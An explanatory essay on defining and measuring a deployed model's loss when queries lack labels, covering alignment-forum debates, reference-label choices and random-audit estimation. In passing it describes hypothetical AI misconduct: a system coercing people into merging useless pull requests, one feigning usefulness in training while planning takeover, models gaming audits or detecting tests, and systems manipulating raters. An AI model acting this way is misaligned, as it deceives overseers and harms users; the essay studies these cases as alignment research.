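# What optimal loss means for deployed models when a query has no ground-truth label

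## Why a labelled loss does not settle the right answer to a new query

In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that each pair an input with a label, the recorded right answer or rating. They score the model's output against the label using a loss, a number that is lower when the output matches the label better. The optimal loss is the lowest loss that any model could be expected to reach given the information in the input, and developers can use it as a standard for judging their own model.

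That standard requires labels, which are scarce after release. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's developers. The 372 developers in the sample took about 36,000 turns with the assistant and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. Even those clicks are weak evidence of correctness, since a developer may dislike a right answer they don't understand or like one that is subtly wrong. The other 99.4% of these deployment inputs (queries a model receives in real use after release) had no rating, so it is unclear what it would mean to call an answer to one of them optimal, or how anyone could measure how far it falls short of optimal.

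### Average loss and expected loss

The loss on one example is $\ell(f(x), y)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is its label and $f$ is the model. For example, an assistant might answer employees' yes-or-no questions about whether a company policy covers an expense. The input is the question, the policy and the details of the claim, and the label is the correct answer. A natural loss is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 when the model's answer matches the label and 1 when it does not. For numerical outputs, statisticians more often use the squared loss, $(f(x) - y)^2$.

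On a dataset of $n$ examples, the average loss is

$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The expected loss replaces the dataset with a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of inputs and labels, which describes both how often each input turns up and which labels go with it:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Under the 0–1 loss, this is the model's error rate. Developers can compute the average loss exactly but can only estimate the expected loss, usually by averaging the loss over examples from $P$ that they kept out of training.

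A language model is trained on more than one loss. In the first and largest stage, the input is a passage of text and the label is the word or word fragment that came next. Later stages use human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. A low loss at predicting text is therefore at best indirect evidence that an answer about an expense claim is right.

### Two functions with zero training loss

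Suppose a model has three training examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels −1, 0 and 1. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^3$ both reproduce every label, so both have an average squared loss of zero. At the new input $x = 2$, however, $f$ gives 2 and $g$ gives 8. The training loss does not rank these two answers because it contains no term for $x = 2$.

For any number $c$, the function $x + c(x^3 - x)$ also has zero training loss, because $x^3 - x$ is zero at all three training inputs. Its value at 2 is $2 + 6c$, which can be any number. Anyone who prefers the answer 2 is relying on something besides the loss, perhaps a preference for simple formulas or some knowledge of how the labels were produced.

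Large models have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that in medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and other fields, one training procedure could produce many models that scored equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes this to the objective itself. Developers estimate the loss on data from the training domain, so by definition it does not determine how a model performs elsewhere.

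Models with similar losses can differ widely in accuracy on a new kind of query. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers (the neural-network design behind current language models) on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The runs differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, and their final losses fell within a 5% band. They then trained each model further to compute the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model scored 0.89 on new questions of that kind, but accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 on questions that mixed the two groups of cities.

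The original loss partly predicted which models would cope with mixed questions (the correlation was −0.41), but not well enough to choose a model by. Fifteen of the 278 runs scored 0.30 or more, and only two of those were among the 27 runs with the lowest loss. This is a toy world, and the size of the spread may not carry over to commercial systems. But it shows that real training runs can produce models that differ as $f$ and $g$ do, without anyone constructing them by hand.

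Models that agree in training can also differ in which rule they have learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a simulated environment. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the rules "get the coin" and "go to that spot" scored the same. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

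For a language model, the rival rules may be harder to tell apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a human engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the model might learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both rules are optimal on the training data, but they give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. It proves that in such an environment, a training method indifferent between equally capable models may return the one that imitates the evaluator. The result depends on that indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions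 over others, which could help or hurt, but the labels alone do not supply this bias.

### The optimal predictor and excess loss

More data would remove some of this ambiguity, so it helps to imagine unlimited data, enough to know $P$ exactly. The best possible model then picks, for each input, the answer with the lowest expected loss over the labels that this input receives. Under squared loss that answer is the mean label given the input, $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. The reason is a short identity for the expected loss of any answer $a$:

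$$\mathbb{E}[(a - y)^2 \mid x] = (a - m(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x).$$

Expanding the square around $m(x)$ gives $(a - m(x))^2$, the variance, and a cross term that averages to zero. Only $(a - m(x))^2$ still depends on the answer after averaging, and it is zero when $a = m(x)$. The variance remains whatever the model answers.

Suppose an expense policy is vague about hotel laundry, and 70% of reviewers would approve a certain claim while 30% would refuse it. Approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, and the label comes from one reviewer picked at random. The mean label is 0.7 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so no model can have an expected squared loss below 0.21. A model that answers 1 has an expected loss of (1 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.30. Its excess loss, the gap between its loss and the optimum, is 0.09.

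A better model with the same input can reduce only the excess over the optimal loss. A team that tracks the raw loss may spend months trying to lower an error rate that is mostly disagreement between reviewers. The best answer also depends on the choice of loss. Under the 0–1 loss, the optimal reply to the laundry question is a plain yes, and the optimal loss is 0.3.

Even if we know $P$, the expected loss gives no weight to inputs that $P$ does not cover, so a model's answers there can be anything without affecting its expected loss. If $P$ produces only the inputs −1, 0 and 1, no number of examples can distinguish $x$ from $x^3$, because the two functions are equal at all three. The optimal predictor is undefined at $x = 2$, because $P$ defines no label distribution there to average.

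Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, treat this as a general limit on inference. Outside the range of the observed inputs, the data do not determine the mean label without added assumptions. They give the example of a doctor who wants to apply the results of a drug trial on adults to infants. To bound the unknown function outside the observed range, they assume that its slope there stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside the range. This assumption can fail. If the labels follow $x^3$ and the data cover the whole interval from −1 to 1, the slope there runs from 0 to 3, so the assumption puts the value at $x = 2$ between 1 and 4, but the true value is 8.

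A query can be new without lying outside $P$. Almost any long prompt is one that the model has never seen word for word, and held-out tests do measure average performance on new inputs of a familiar kind. But user traffic supplies only inputs. Until somebody specifies which label each deployment input would receive, the expected loss over that traffic has no definition, however familiar the inputs are. (Part of the dispute over "outer" and "inner" alignment, roughly whether a loss expresses the intended goal and whether the trained model pursues it, concerns this same gap.)

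### Four kinds of missing label

The reason a label is missing determines what can be done about it. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and listed the lack of true labels among 19 recurring obstacles to monitoring. They include labels that are delayed, missing, selectively observed or altered by an intervention. For judging a language model's answers, it is more useful to divide missing labels into four kinds.

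A forecast has no label until the event happens or fails to happen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026. Most of the models in that test came out after that date, so the researchers had to check that the models had not been trained on the outcomes. Sometimes the label never comes because people act on the prediction. A bank that refuses a loan after a model predicts default will not learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

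Other labels can be bought. For example, a company could pay a tax accountant for an hour's work to check a chatbot's answer about a deduction. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes the usual constraints as strict labelling budgets combined with extremely low error rates. This combination is awkward because, if one answer in a thousand is wrong, labelling a thousand randomly chosen answers will turn up only one mistake on average.

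Some queries also have a definite answer that the available reviewers cannot judge, however much the developers spend. The subtly faulty code is one example. Friedl and colleagues give a simpler one, a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. If nobody measured the sunshine, the developers cannot check an answer about whether the sun shone, although it either did or did not. New instruments can make such answers checkable. Astronomers had only inferred Neptune's position until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846.

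Philosophers dispute whether questions of value have true answers. Two people can agree on what an expense policy says and costs but still disagree about whether it is fair to part-time staff. A survey of a thousand employees would produce a thousand labels, and a model could predict their mean perfectly, but that would not settle whether the majority is right about fairness.

### The expense assistant and three families of definition

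Later calculations reuse the expense assistant with fixed numbers. It answers 1,000,000 yes-or-no questions a month about whether the policy covers an expense, and 4% of its answers, or 40,000 a month, are wrong. For simplicity, the calculations assume that this policy, unlike the one that was vague about laundry, gives every question exactly one correct answer, and that the input contains everything needed to work it out. The optimal loss is then zero, so the whole error rate of 0.04 is excess loss.

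The company does not know the 4%. It has a million questions and a million answers. If its employees rated answers as rarely as the developers in the study by Nam and colleagues did, it would also have about 6,000 ratings. Many of those would come from people who want their claims paid and would be happy with a wrong yes.

To measure the loss, the company has to decide what counts as the reference label, the label that a chosen definition assigns to a query with none on record. The candidate definitions form three families:

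- An overseer definition takes the label to be what a chosen person, group or assisted process would have said if asked. Paul Christiano, in the essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes a model trained to this standard as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly", and the company could apply it by auditing, that is, by having an expense officer label some questions after the assistant has answered them.
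- A consistency definition looks for answers that could all be right together, so that a yes to a $60 taxi and a no to a $50 taxi, under the same spending limit and with all else equal, reveal at least one mistake without showing which answer is wrong.
- A proxy definition puts a measurable signal in place of the label, such as whether the finance department later paid the claim, or the verdict of a judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs).

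## Deciding whose judgement counts as the missing label

The company has to define the loss on its million questions before measuring it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had the same problem when trying to describe what a training objective would produce if training worked perfectly.

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an objective "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. Roughly, that means the goal the model appears to pursue would not lead it to do anything people judge to be bad or dangerous. (Researchers also call this property "outer alignment at optimum".) Nobody has infinite data, so a footnote gives a more usable condition: the model should "always have optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters". For every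 input $x$ that the model receives, before or after release, its answer $f(x)$ should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\mid x] = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(a, y)\mid x].$$

On a deployment input, neither side has a value until somebody specifies $y$. The inputs need defining too. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that optimal performance is meaningless without both a loss function and a data distribution on which to evaluate it.

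### Which inputs the optimum covers

In the comments on Hubinger's post, the researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the condition should cover all inputs that the model *could* ever encounter. Any real model receives only finitely many inputs, so a lookup table with the best answer to each of them would have optimal loss. Hubinger declined the change because the inputs a model could encounter depend on a counterfactual, which makes them harder to define, and he needed only the optimal answer on every input the model actually receives, including in deployment. Another commenter thought this did not answer Ngo's objection, because if the lookup table is not intent aligned, then at least one optimal model always fails the test and no objective can be outer aligned.

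The lookup table is less of a problem when measuring a deployed model. If the expense assistant had answered last month's million questions correctly from a table, its loss for that month would be zero, and every employee would have had the right answer. Predicting next month's loss is harder, because the assistant could give any answer to a question that isn't in the table. To make that prediction, the company needs a distribution of questions and some reason to think that next month's questions will come from it.

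Ngo also asked which environment the definition refers to when a system acts in a world that keeps changing. Hubinger answered that he meant the deployment environment, but conceded that the reward used in training may not be clearly defined everywhere in the world. Where it isn't, he wrote, outer alignment begins to fail as a concept. An unlabelled expense question is a mild case of this, since the training process assigned it no reward and there are several ways to assign one.

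One response is to accept the stronger requirement that Hubinger turned down. *Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022) proposes a function $J(\pi)$ that scores a whole policy $\pi$ (the rule by which a system chooses its actions), including what it would do in situations that never came up in training. The developers then look for a policy whose score is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. To prove anything about that score, they would need a formal model of the world in which the policy acts. Erik Jenner, commenting on the proposal, thought that defining the environment so robustly was hopelessly intractable. A policy might score well in the modelled world, but detect when it is in the real world instead and do harm there.

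davidad replied that the accuracy of the world model limits this danger. If the model and reality differ by 1% in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), the error should add no more than about one percentage point to the chance of failure. For a single fixed policy this follows from the definition, since failure is an event. But the distance has to be small for the events which that particular policy brings about, and a policy that seeks out states the modellers overlooked could make it much larger than 1%.

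John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a separate problem with "infinite data" in a thread with Hubinger and Ngo. Unlimited examples from one distribution do not help if deployment follows a different one. A participant suggested that the infinite data should include both training and deployment inputs, but Wentworth replied that this did not specify the proportions. A mixture with 25% training data can have a different optimal policy from one with 98%. Hubinger replied that in supervised learning a perfect model has to be right on every data point, however rare. Wentworth answered that this holds only if identical inputs always have the same label. Two patients could in principle produce the same MRI image although only one has cancer, and the best guess for that image then depends on how often each case occurs.

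The hotel-laundry claim works the same way. Suppose 70% of reviewers approved it in training, but after a budget cut that the input does not mention, only 20% would approve it. Suppose also that the claim is equally common in both periods. If a share $\lambda$ of the data comes from deployment, the mean label is

$$m_\lambda = 0.7(1-\lambda) + 0.2\lambda = 0.7 - 0.5\lambda.$$

With 98% training data, $\lambda$ is 0.02 and the mean is 0.69, so the optimal answer under the 0–1 loss is yes. With 25% training data, $\lambda$ is 0.75 and the mean is 0.325, so the optimal answer is no. The answer changes at $\lambda = 0.4$. If the claim had a single label that never changed, $\lambda$ would not affect the optimal answer, as Hubinger said. Wentworth replied that real learners treat many different inputs as alike, so the labels within a group of similar inputs can conflict even if no input ever repeats.

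For monitoring, the choice of mixture is easy. The company wants to know about the questions its employees ask, so it should set $\lambda$ to 1 and choose a period over which to average. If $D$ is the distribution of questions in that period and $R$ is the rule that supplies the reference labels, the quantity to measure is

$$L_R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y_R(x))].$$

The company has a million draws from $D$ in its logs. It still has to choose $R$.

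### Two objectives behind a merged pull request

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, devised two scenarios that show how much this choice matters. In the first, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Human programmers review each pull request and merge it if they judge it useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After release, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

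In the second scenario, the training and the correct judgements are the same, but the system noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful code to gain the programmers' trust while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether the failure in each scenario was outer misalignment (the objective was at fault) or inner misalignment (the objective was fine but the trained system pursues something else). Most called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more detail. If the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner or ambiguous.

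Shah traces the trouble to the objective itself. It could be the usefulness of the pull request as a programmer judges it, or it could be the probability that the programmer clicks "merge". Some invented numbers show how the two come apart:

| What the system does | Usefulness, as a free programmer would judge it | Probability of a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a useful change to ordinary review | 1 | 0.95 |
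| Submits print statements to ordinary review | 0 | 0.02 |
| Submits print statements to coerced reviewers | 0 | 1 |

During training the system cannot coerce anyone, so only the first two rows are available, and both objectives favour useful code. After release, the third row also becomes available. If the loss is one minus the score, coercion is then optimal under the merge objective, and the useful change has an excess loss of 0.05. Under the usefulness objective, the useful change is optimal and coercion has an excess loss of 1, the worst possible.

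To judge whether the farms are optimal, someone has to say what reward people would have given in a situation that training never included. This requires deciding whether the programmer would be free to refuse. Each answer describes a different counterfactual, and "optimal" has no meaning on these inputs until the developers pick one.

### Candidate reference labels

The expense assistant has a much duller job than Shah's system, but the company faces the same choice.

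| Reference label | For an expense question | What it demands | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical labelling process as it would run | The rating that would end up in the database | A prediction of what the people and computers involved would really do | A model can score well by changing the rater or the database |
| The same process, protected from the model's influence | The expense officer's verdict, if the assistant could not sway it | A line between informing the officer and manipulating them | A reviewer who has to read the answer is open to influence from it |
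| An idealised overseer | The officer's verdict with more time, knowledge and help | A decision about which improvements to imagine | Two idealisations can disagree, and nobody can observe either |
| The training-time grader run on the new input | The score from whatever program graded the training answers | A grader that accepts the new input | The grader's mistakes become correct by definition |
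| No referent | None | Nothing | Without a loss there is no error rate |

**The physical process** has the advantage of always producing an outcome. Finnveden notes that when a system acts in the real world, each action eventually leads to some reward, so developers can define optimal performance as whatever earns the most reward. But the system may then gain by changing the events that determine its reward. For example, a forecaster whose forecasts people act on could do well by making self-fulfilling predictions.

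The evaluator can change as well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user, Bob, and a system that at each step either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Bob as he is now rates being shown such material at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. One way to score the system over $H$ steps is to let Bob judge each action $a_t$ in his state of mind at that moment, $\theta_t$:

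$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t) = -100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

if the system shows him the material every time. Over any horizon longer than two steps, this is the optimal policy, although Bob at the outset would have hated it.

One way to protect Bob from influence is to let his original state of mind, $\theta_0$, judge every step, so that the system should never show him the material. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes it optimal to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would later have stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call a case like Bob's normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal under every state of mind the person could reach. They compared eight ways of choosing among those states. Some led to undesirable influence, and others were so restrictive that in many settings the only optimal behaviour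 was to do nothing.

They also found that the influence could look welcome when the same mathematics was given a different story. An expense officer who reads the assistant's explanations for a year may start approving claims that she used to refuse. Perhaps the assistant has worn her down, or perhaps she has learned what the policy says. Her approval record would look the same either way, so the company has to judge for itself which kinds of influence are legitimate. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo avoids part of this difficulty by categorising tampering with the reward process separately from both inner and outer misalignment.

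Protection also requires a labeller who can be separated from the rest of the world. In Finnveden's causal notation, the target for human-labelled data is $p(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of labels if someone gave the labeller the input $x$ and changed nothing else. A model trained to continue internet text learns $p(y \mid x)$, in which the input is also evidence about who wrote it. Given a prompt that begins "Hi I'm Lukas and", such a model has to infer what sort of person is writing. The $do$ version would continue the text as a random human would after discovering that they had just typed those words, which is a strange thing to want a model to predict. The expense assistant's questions go to an identifiable reviewer, so the protected definition at least makes sense for them.

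**An idealised overseer.** If the officer is sometimes wrong, the company might prefer the verdict of a better officer. *The Pointers Problem* lists several proposals for improving on human judgement. One uses the answer a person would give with help from other people, who have the same kind of help themselves. Another uses the winner of an idealised debate between AI systems with human judges. A third, coherent extrapolated volition, uses what people would think if they were smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. The post notes that saying people evaluate their own values imprecisely is easier than saying what a more precise evaluation would be. Knowing more, for example, does not determine a single verdict. An officer who knew more about the company's finances might refuse the laundry claim, while one who knew more from staying in hotels might approve it.

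The **training-time grader** is the most practical candidate, because a reward model or a set of software tests will return a score for almost any input of the right format, though the score may not be worth caring about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared such a grader with human judgement. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives models real software issues to fix and checks their code by running tests. Four active maintainers, from three of the projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written what.

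The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had already passed real review. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for noise. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, down from a gap of about 35 points. Some rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the issue. Newer models might do better, and these models had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The comparison still shows that a developer who uses the test suite as the reference label can report a much smaller loss than one who uses the maintainers' judgement.

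Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so a different but valid solution can fail them. But in its own sample, METR found that the grader had rejected valid code on only one of 27 issues.

The human definitions have a problem too, because only 68% of the human changes passed again, when nearly all should have if maintainers' verdicts were stable. The review conditions may explain some of the disagreement. Reviewers worked without their usual automated checks, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, and the projects' standards may have changed since the original merge. A usable definition therefore has to state who reviews the answer, when, and with what tools. Some disagreement would probably remain even then, making the reference label a distribution over verdicts and the optimal loss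 greater than zero.

The remaining option is to say that an unlabelled query has no right answer as far as the loss is concerned. The forum thread *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective* sets out four readings of what developers trained the model to do: predict the next word, predict it on the assumption that the text is typical of the internet in 2019, predict the next word of a random passage from the training dataset, or predict the next word of a random passage from the part of the dataset that the model saw. The last two fit the training process most closely, but they leave the model's performance undefined on any prompt from outside the dataset. One commenter accepts this, replying that there is "no fact of the matter" about the training signal for text on which nobody trained the model, although one can still discuss what the signal would have been. This position is consistent, but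 a company that adopted it could not say that its assistant gets 4% of new questions wrong.

### Whether labels that nobody gave can matter

Some researchers would be content with that, because they doubt that hypothetical labels are worth discussing. One reader replied to Shah that developers can often find out what reward they would have given, by running the reward model or asking the human labellers. But the reader objected that the answer doesn't explain why a model failed, because a reward that nobody gave had no causal effect on the model. Shah agreed that this was a good reason to be sceptical of classifying failures by objective.

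Shah had already described an alternative that uses only the feedback developers actually gave. A failure is outer misalignment if that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly from it. This removes the need to imagine rewards on new inputs, but someone still has to define good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both pull-request scenarios are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for good reasons, the first scenario becomes ambiguous and the second becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to deceive them. Shah eventually recommended that people stop sorting failures this way.

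Ngo's framings progress in a similar direction. The simplest is to evaluate the original reward function in the new environment, but Ngo notes that when the environment is very different, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the function, even if the rewards came from human evaluators. A refinement focuses on causes, namely how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. A further framing concerns the goals that the system has come to represent internally.

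Alex Turner objects that "loss function" can refer to the computations that physically update a network, the mathematical function they implement, something that supposedly encodes a goal, or a quantity that the trained system wants to minimise. He would keep the first two senses and drop the third. For example, a loss "aligned with" writing good novels might be one that is low only when the system has written a good novel, one whose minimum in some idealised learning problem is the text of good novels, or one that in practice trains a model to write them. A loss could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares the loss to a chisel, which shapes the network and does not itself have to express what the developers want.

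This seems right as an account of why models fail. A company that finds a 4% error rate knows nothing yet about its cause, and examining the training data would help more than speculating about rewards the company never gave. Similarly, a low loss against some reference label does not show that the model is trying to match that label.

But the causal argument does not apply to measurement, because a label can be the standard for an answer without having helped cause it. Suppose two companies run identical copies of an expense assistant, with the same vague policy on hotel laundry, and both copies approve the same claim. The first company's expense officer would have approved it, and the second's would have refused. The training history, input and answer are the same in both companies, yet the 0–1 loss against the officer's verdict is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Information about how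 the model produced its answer could not reveal that difference.

The separation is less sharp when training continues after release, as in the systems Ngo considers, which are updated from feedback during deployment. If the expense company collects labels on live questions and trains on them, those labels affect later versions of the assistant. Any flaw in the chosen reference then becomes a flaw in the training signal, which is a reason to define the reference before collecting the labels.

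For the expense assistant, a reasonable choice is the protected version of the human process. The reference label for a question is the yes or no that a designated expense officer would give within the normal review time, working from the question, the policy and the details of the claim, without seeing the assistant's answer. Hiding the answer prevents it from influencing her directly, though the assistant could still influence her more slowly through colleagues who have grown used to its answers. This protection works only for short answers that the officer can produce independently, because a reviewer of code or long advice has to read the answer to judge it. If the officer always finds the one correct answer that the policy gives, the assistant's loss against this label is the 4% assumed earlier. The company can obtain the label for any question by asking her.

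## Labelling a random sample of live queries

The expense officer could label any given question, but the assistant receives a million a month. At five minutes each, labelling them all would take more than 500 people working full-time. Under Christiano's proposal, counterfactual oversight, she labels only a small random sample. The target for every answer is still what she would have said if asked, and the sample is enough to estimate how often the assistant's answers differ from it.

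### A coin toss after each answer

Christiano describes the arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay archived on the website Arbital. Whenever an autonomous system needs human feedback, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 times. On heads it consults a human overseer, and on tails it consults nobody. Either way, it predicts what the overseer would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the system should make its decision before anyone chooses whether to label it. For the expense assistant, the steps are:

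1. An employee asks a question, and the assistant commits to a yes or a no.
2. A random number generator that the assistant cannot predict decides whether to audit the question, with a probability that the company has set.
3. If the question comes up for audit, the expense officer gives her own verdict.
4. The company records the loss on the committed answer, then trains the assistant on the new label.

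The order in step 4 lets the company use the same label for both measurement and training. After the assistant trains on a label, its score on that question is only a training loss.

The employee does not have to wait for the officer. She can spend an hour on a question the assistant answered in a second, so she can label more carefully than someone who has to approve answers at the pace of live traffic. Christiano notes that a group, or even a whole democracy, could fill the role.

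How often to consult the overseer depends on how well the system predicts people. A strong predictor could work with very few labels, as long as the overseer sees enough cases to stay in practice, while a weak one needs them regularly. If one query in 100,000 were labelled, the company would get about ten labels a month. That might be enough to train a very capable assistant, but it is too few to measure its error rate. If the error rate were 4%, the ten labels would contain no errors in about two months out of three.

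The case for random selection is that it makes the audited questions just like the others. Let $R$ be 1 if the company audits a question and 0 if not, and let $y$ be the label that the officer would give if asked, whether or not anyone asks. If every question has the same chance of an audit, regardless of its content, answer and label, then

$$P(x, f(x), y \mid R = 1) = P(x, f(x), y \mid R = 0),$$

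and the expected loss is the same in both groups. Christiano regards this as a formal guarantee: the data used for training cannot differ noticeably from the rest of the live traffic.

An old dataset offers no such guarantee. Suppose every claim in it that mentioned a client was allowable, and the assistant learned to approve claims on that word alone. Live claims that break the pattern will be as common in the audits as in the rest of the traffic, so the officer's labels will expose the shortcut. But the selection has to be unpredictable. If the company always audited the first 2,000 questions of the month, an assistant could do well on those and badly on the rest, and a model that recognises tests could do the same. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator, but thinks it is useful to know that a nearly perfect solution exists for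 extreme cases.

According to Christiano, with a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or one that would also have happened under human oversight. Audits can measure the first kind but not the second, because the overseer's mistake would then be used as the reference label.

### Estimating the loss from a few labels

Suppose there are $N$ queries, and the answer to query $i$ has loss $\ell_i$. The company audits that query with probability $\pi_i$, and $R_i$ is 1 if it does so and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the average loss is

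$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,\ell_i.$$

Each audited loss counts $1/\pi_i$ times, so an error that had a 1% chance of an audit counts as 100 errors. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the authors of a 1952 paper. It is unbiased because the average value of $R_i$ is $\pi_i$, which cancels the division:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{L}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i.$$

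The cancellation requires every query to have a known audit probability above zero. Given the information the company used to set that probability, whether a query is audited must also be independent of its correct label. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves the result for a more general estimator that adds a model's guess at each missing label. The estimate is unbiased for the average loss over the $N$ queries even if the guesses are bad. If the queries are independent draws from a wider distribution, it is also unbiased for the expected loss over that distribution.

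The result holds even against an adversary. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) considers an AI labeller that has access to the correct labels and chooses its scores to mislead the auditors. The labeller can make them spend more on labels, but it cannot bias their estimate, because they control the sampling probabilities.

A more ordinary problem is that some selected questions never get labelled. Suppose the officer skips the 100 hardest questions in a sample of 2,000, and those contain 40 of its 80 errors. The remaining labels give an error rate of 2.1% instead of 4%. To avoid this, the company has to get a label for every question it selects, even the tedious ones.

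Now suppose it draws exactly 2,000 of the month's million questions at random, and the officer labels all of them. She finds 80 wrong answers. Each $\pi_i$ is 0.002, so each error counts 500 times, which gives 40,000 wrong answers or 4.0%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{2000}} \approx 0.0044,$$

and the 95% interval is about 3.1% to 4.9%.

This precision comes entirely from the random draw. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the labels establish by themselves from what the sampling adds. Without the random draw, the officer's 2,000 labels establish only that between 80 and 998,080 of the million answers were wrong.

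Choi and colleagues also give $\theta(1-\theta)/\tau^2$ as the number of labels needed for a standard error of $\tau$ when the error rate is $\theta$. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. To know the error rate to within half a percentage point, the company would need about 5,900 labels. The total number of questions hardly matters, so a company with 100 million questions a month would need about the same sample.

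A manager who checks an ordinary 95% interval every day and stops when it looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks each and recalculated the interval after every task. The interval contained the true value at every check in 53.5% of the simulations. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. A confidence sequence requires the system to stay fixed during the audit, so the company would have to start a new one after each retraining.

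### Auditing risky questions more often

The company may care more about some questions than others. Suppose it marks 100,000 of them as risky, perhaps because they involve large sums, and audits these at ten times the rate of the rest:

| | Risky questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the month | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Audit probability | 1% | 0.1% |
| Audited | 1,000 | 900 |
| Found wrong | 100 | 27 |
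| Weight of each error | 100 | 1,000 |
| Estimated wrong answers | 10,000 | 27,000 |

The raw error rate among audited answers is 127 out of 1,900, or 6.7%. This overstates the overall error rate because more than half of the audits went to a group that makes up a tenth of the traffic. The weighted estimate is 37,000 wrong answers in a million, or 3.7%, which is consistent with the true 4%. If the company trains on these labels, it should weight them in the same way, or the assistant will learn mostly from risky questions.

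The 95% interval for the weighted estimate is about 2.7% to 4.7%, wider than a uniform sample of 1,900 would give. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 27 errors in the larger group, because each counts 1,000 times. But the company also learns that the error rate on risky questions is between about 8% and 12%. A uniform sample would have included only about 190 risky questions and given a range roughly twice as wide.

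To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the company should instead make the audit probability proportional to the standard deviation of the loss in each group, a rule called Neyman allocation. Here that means auditing about 310 risky questions and 1,590 others. The gain over uniform sampling is small: uniform sampling has about 6% more variance in this example, and it had 7.7% more than the best possible allocation in simulations by Ameur and colleagues.

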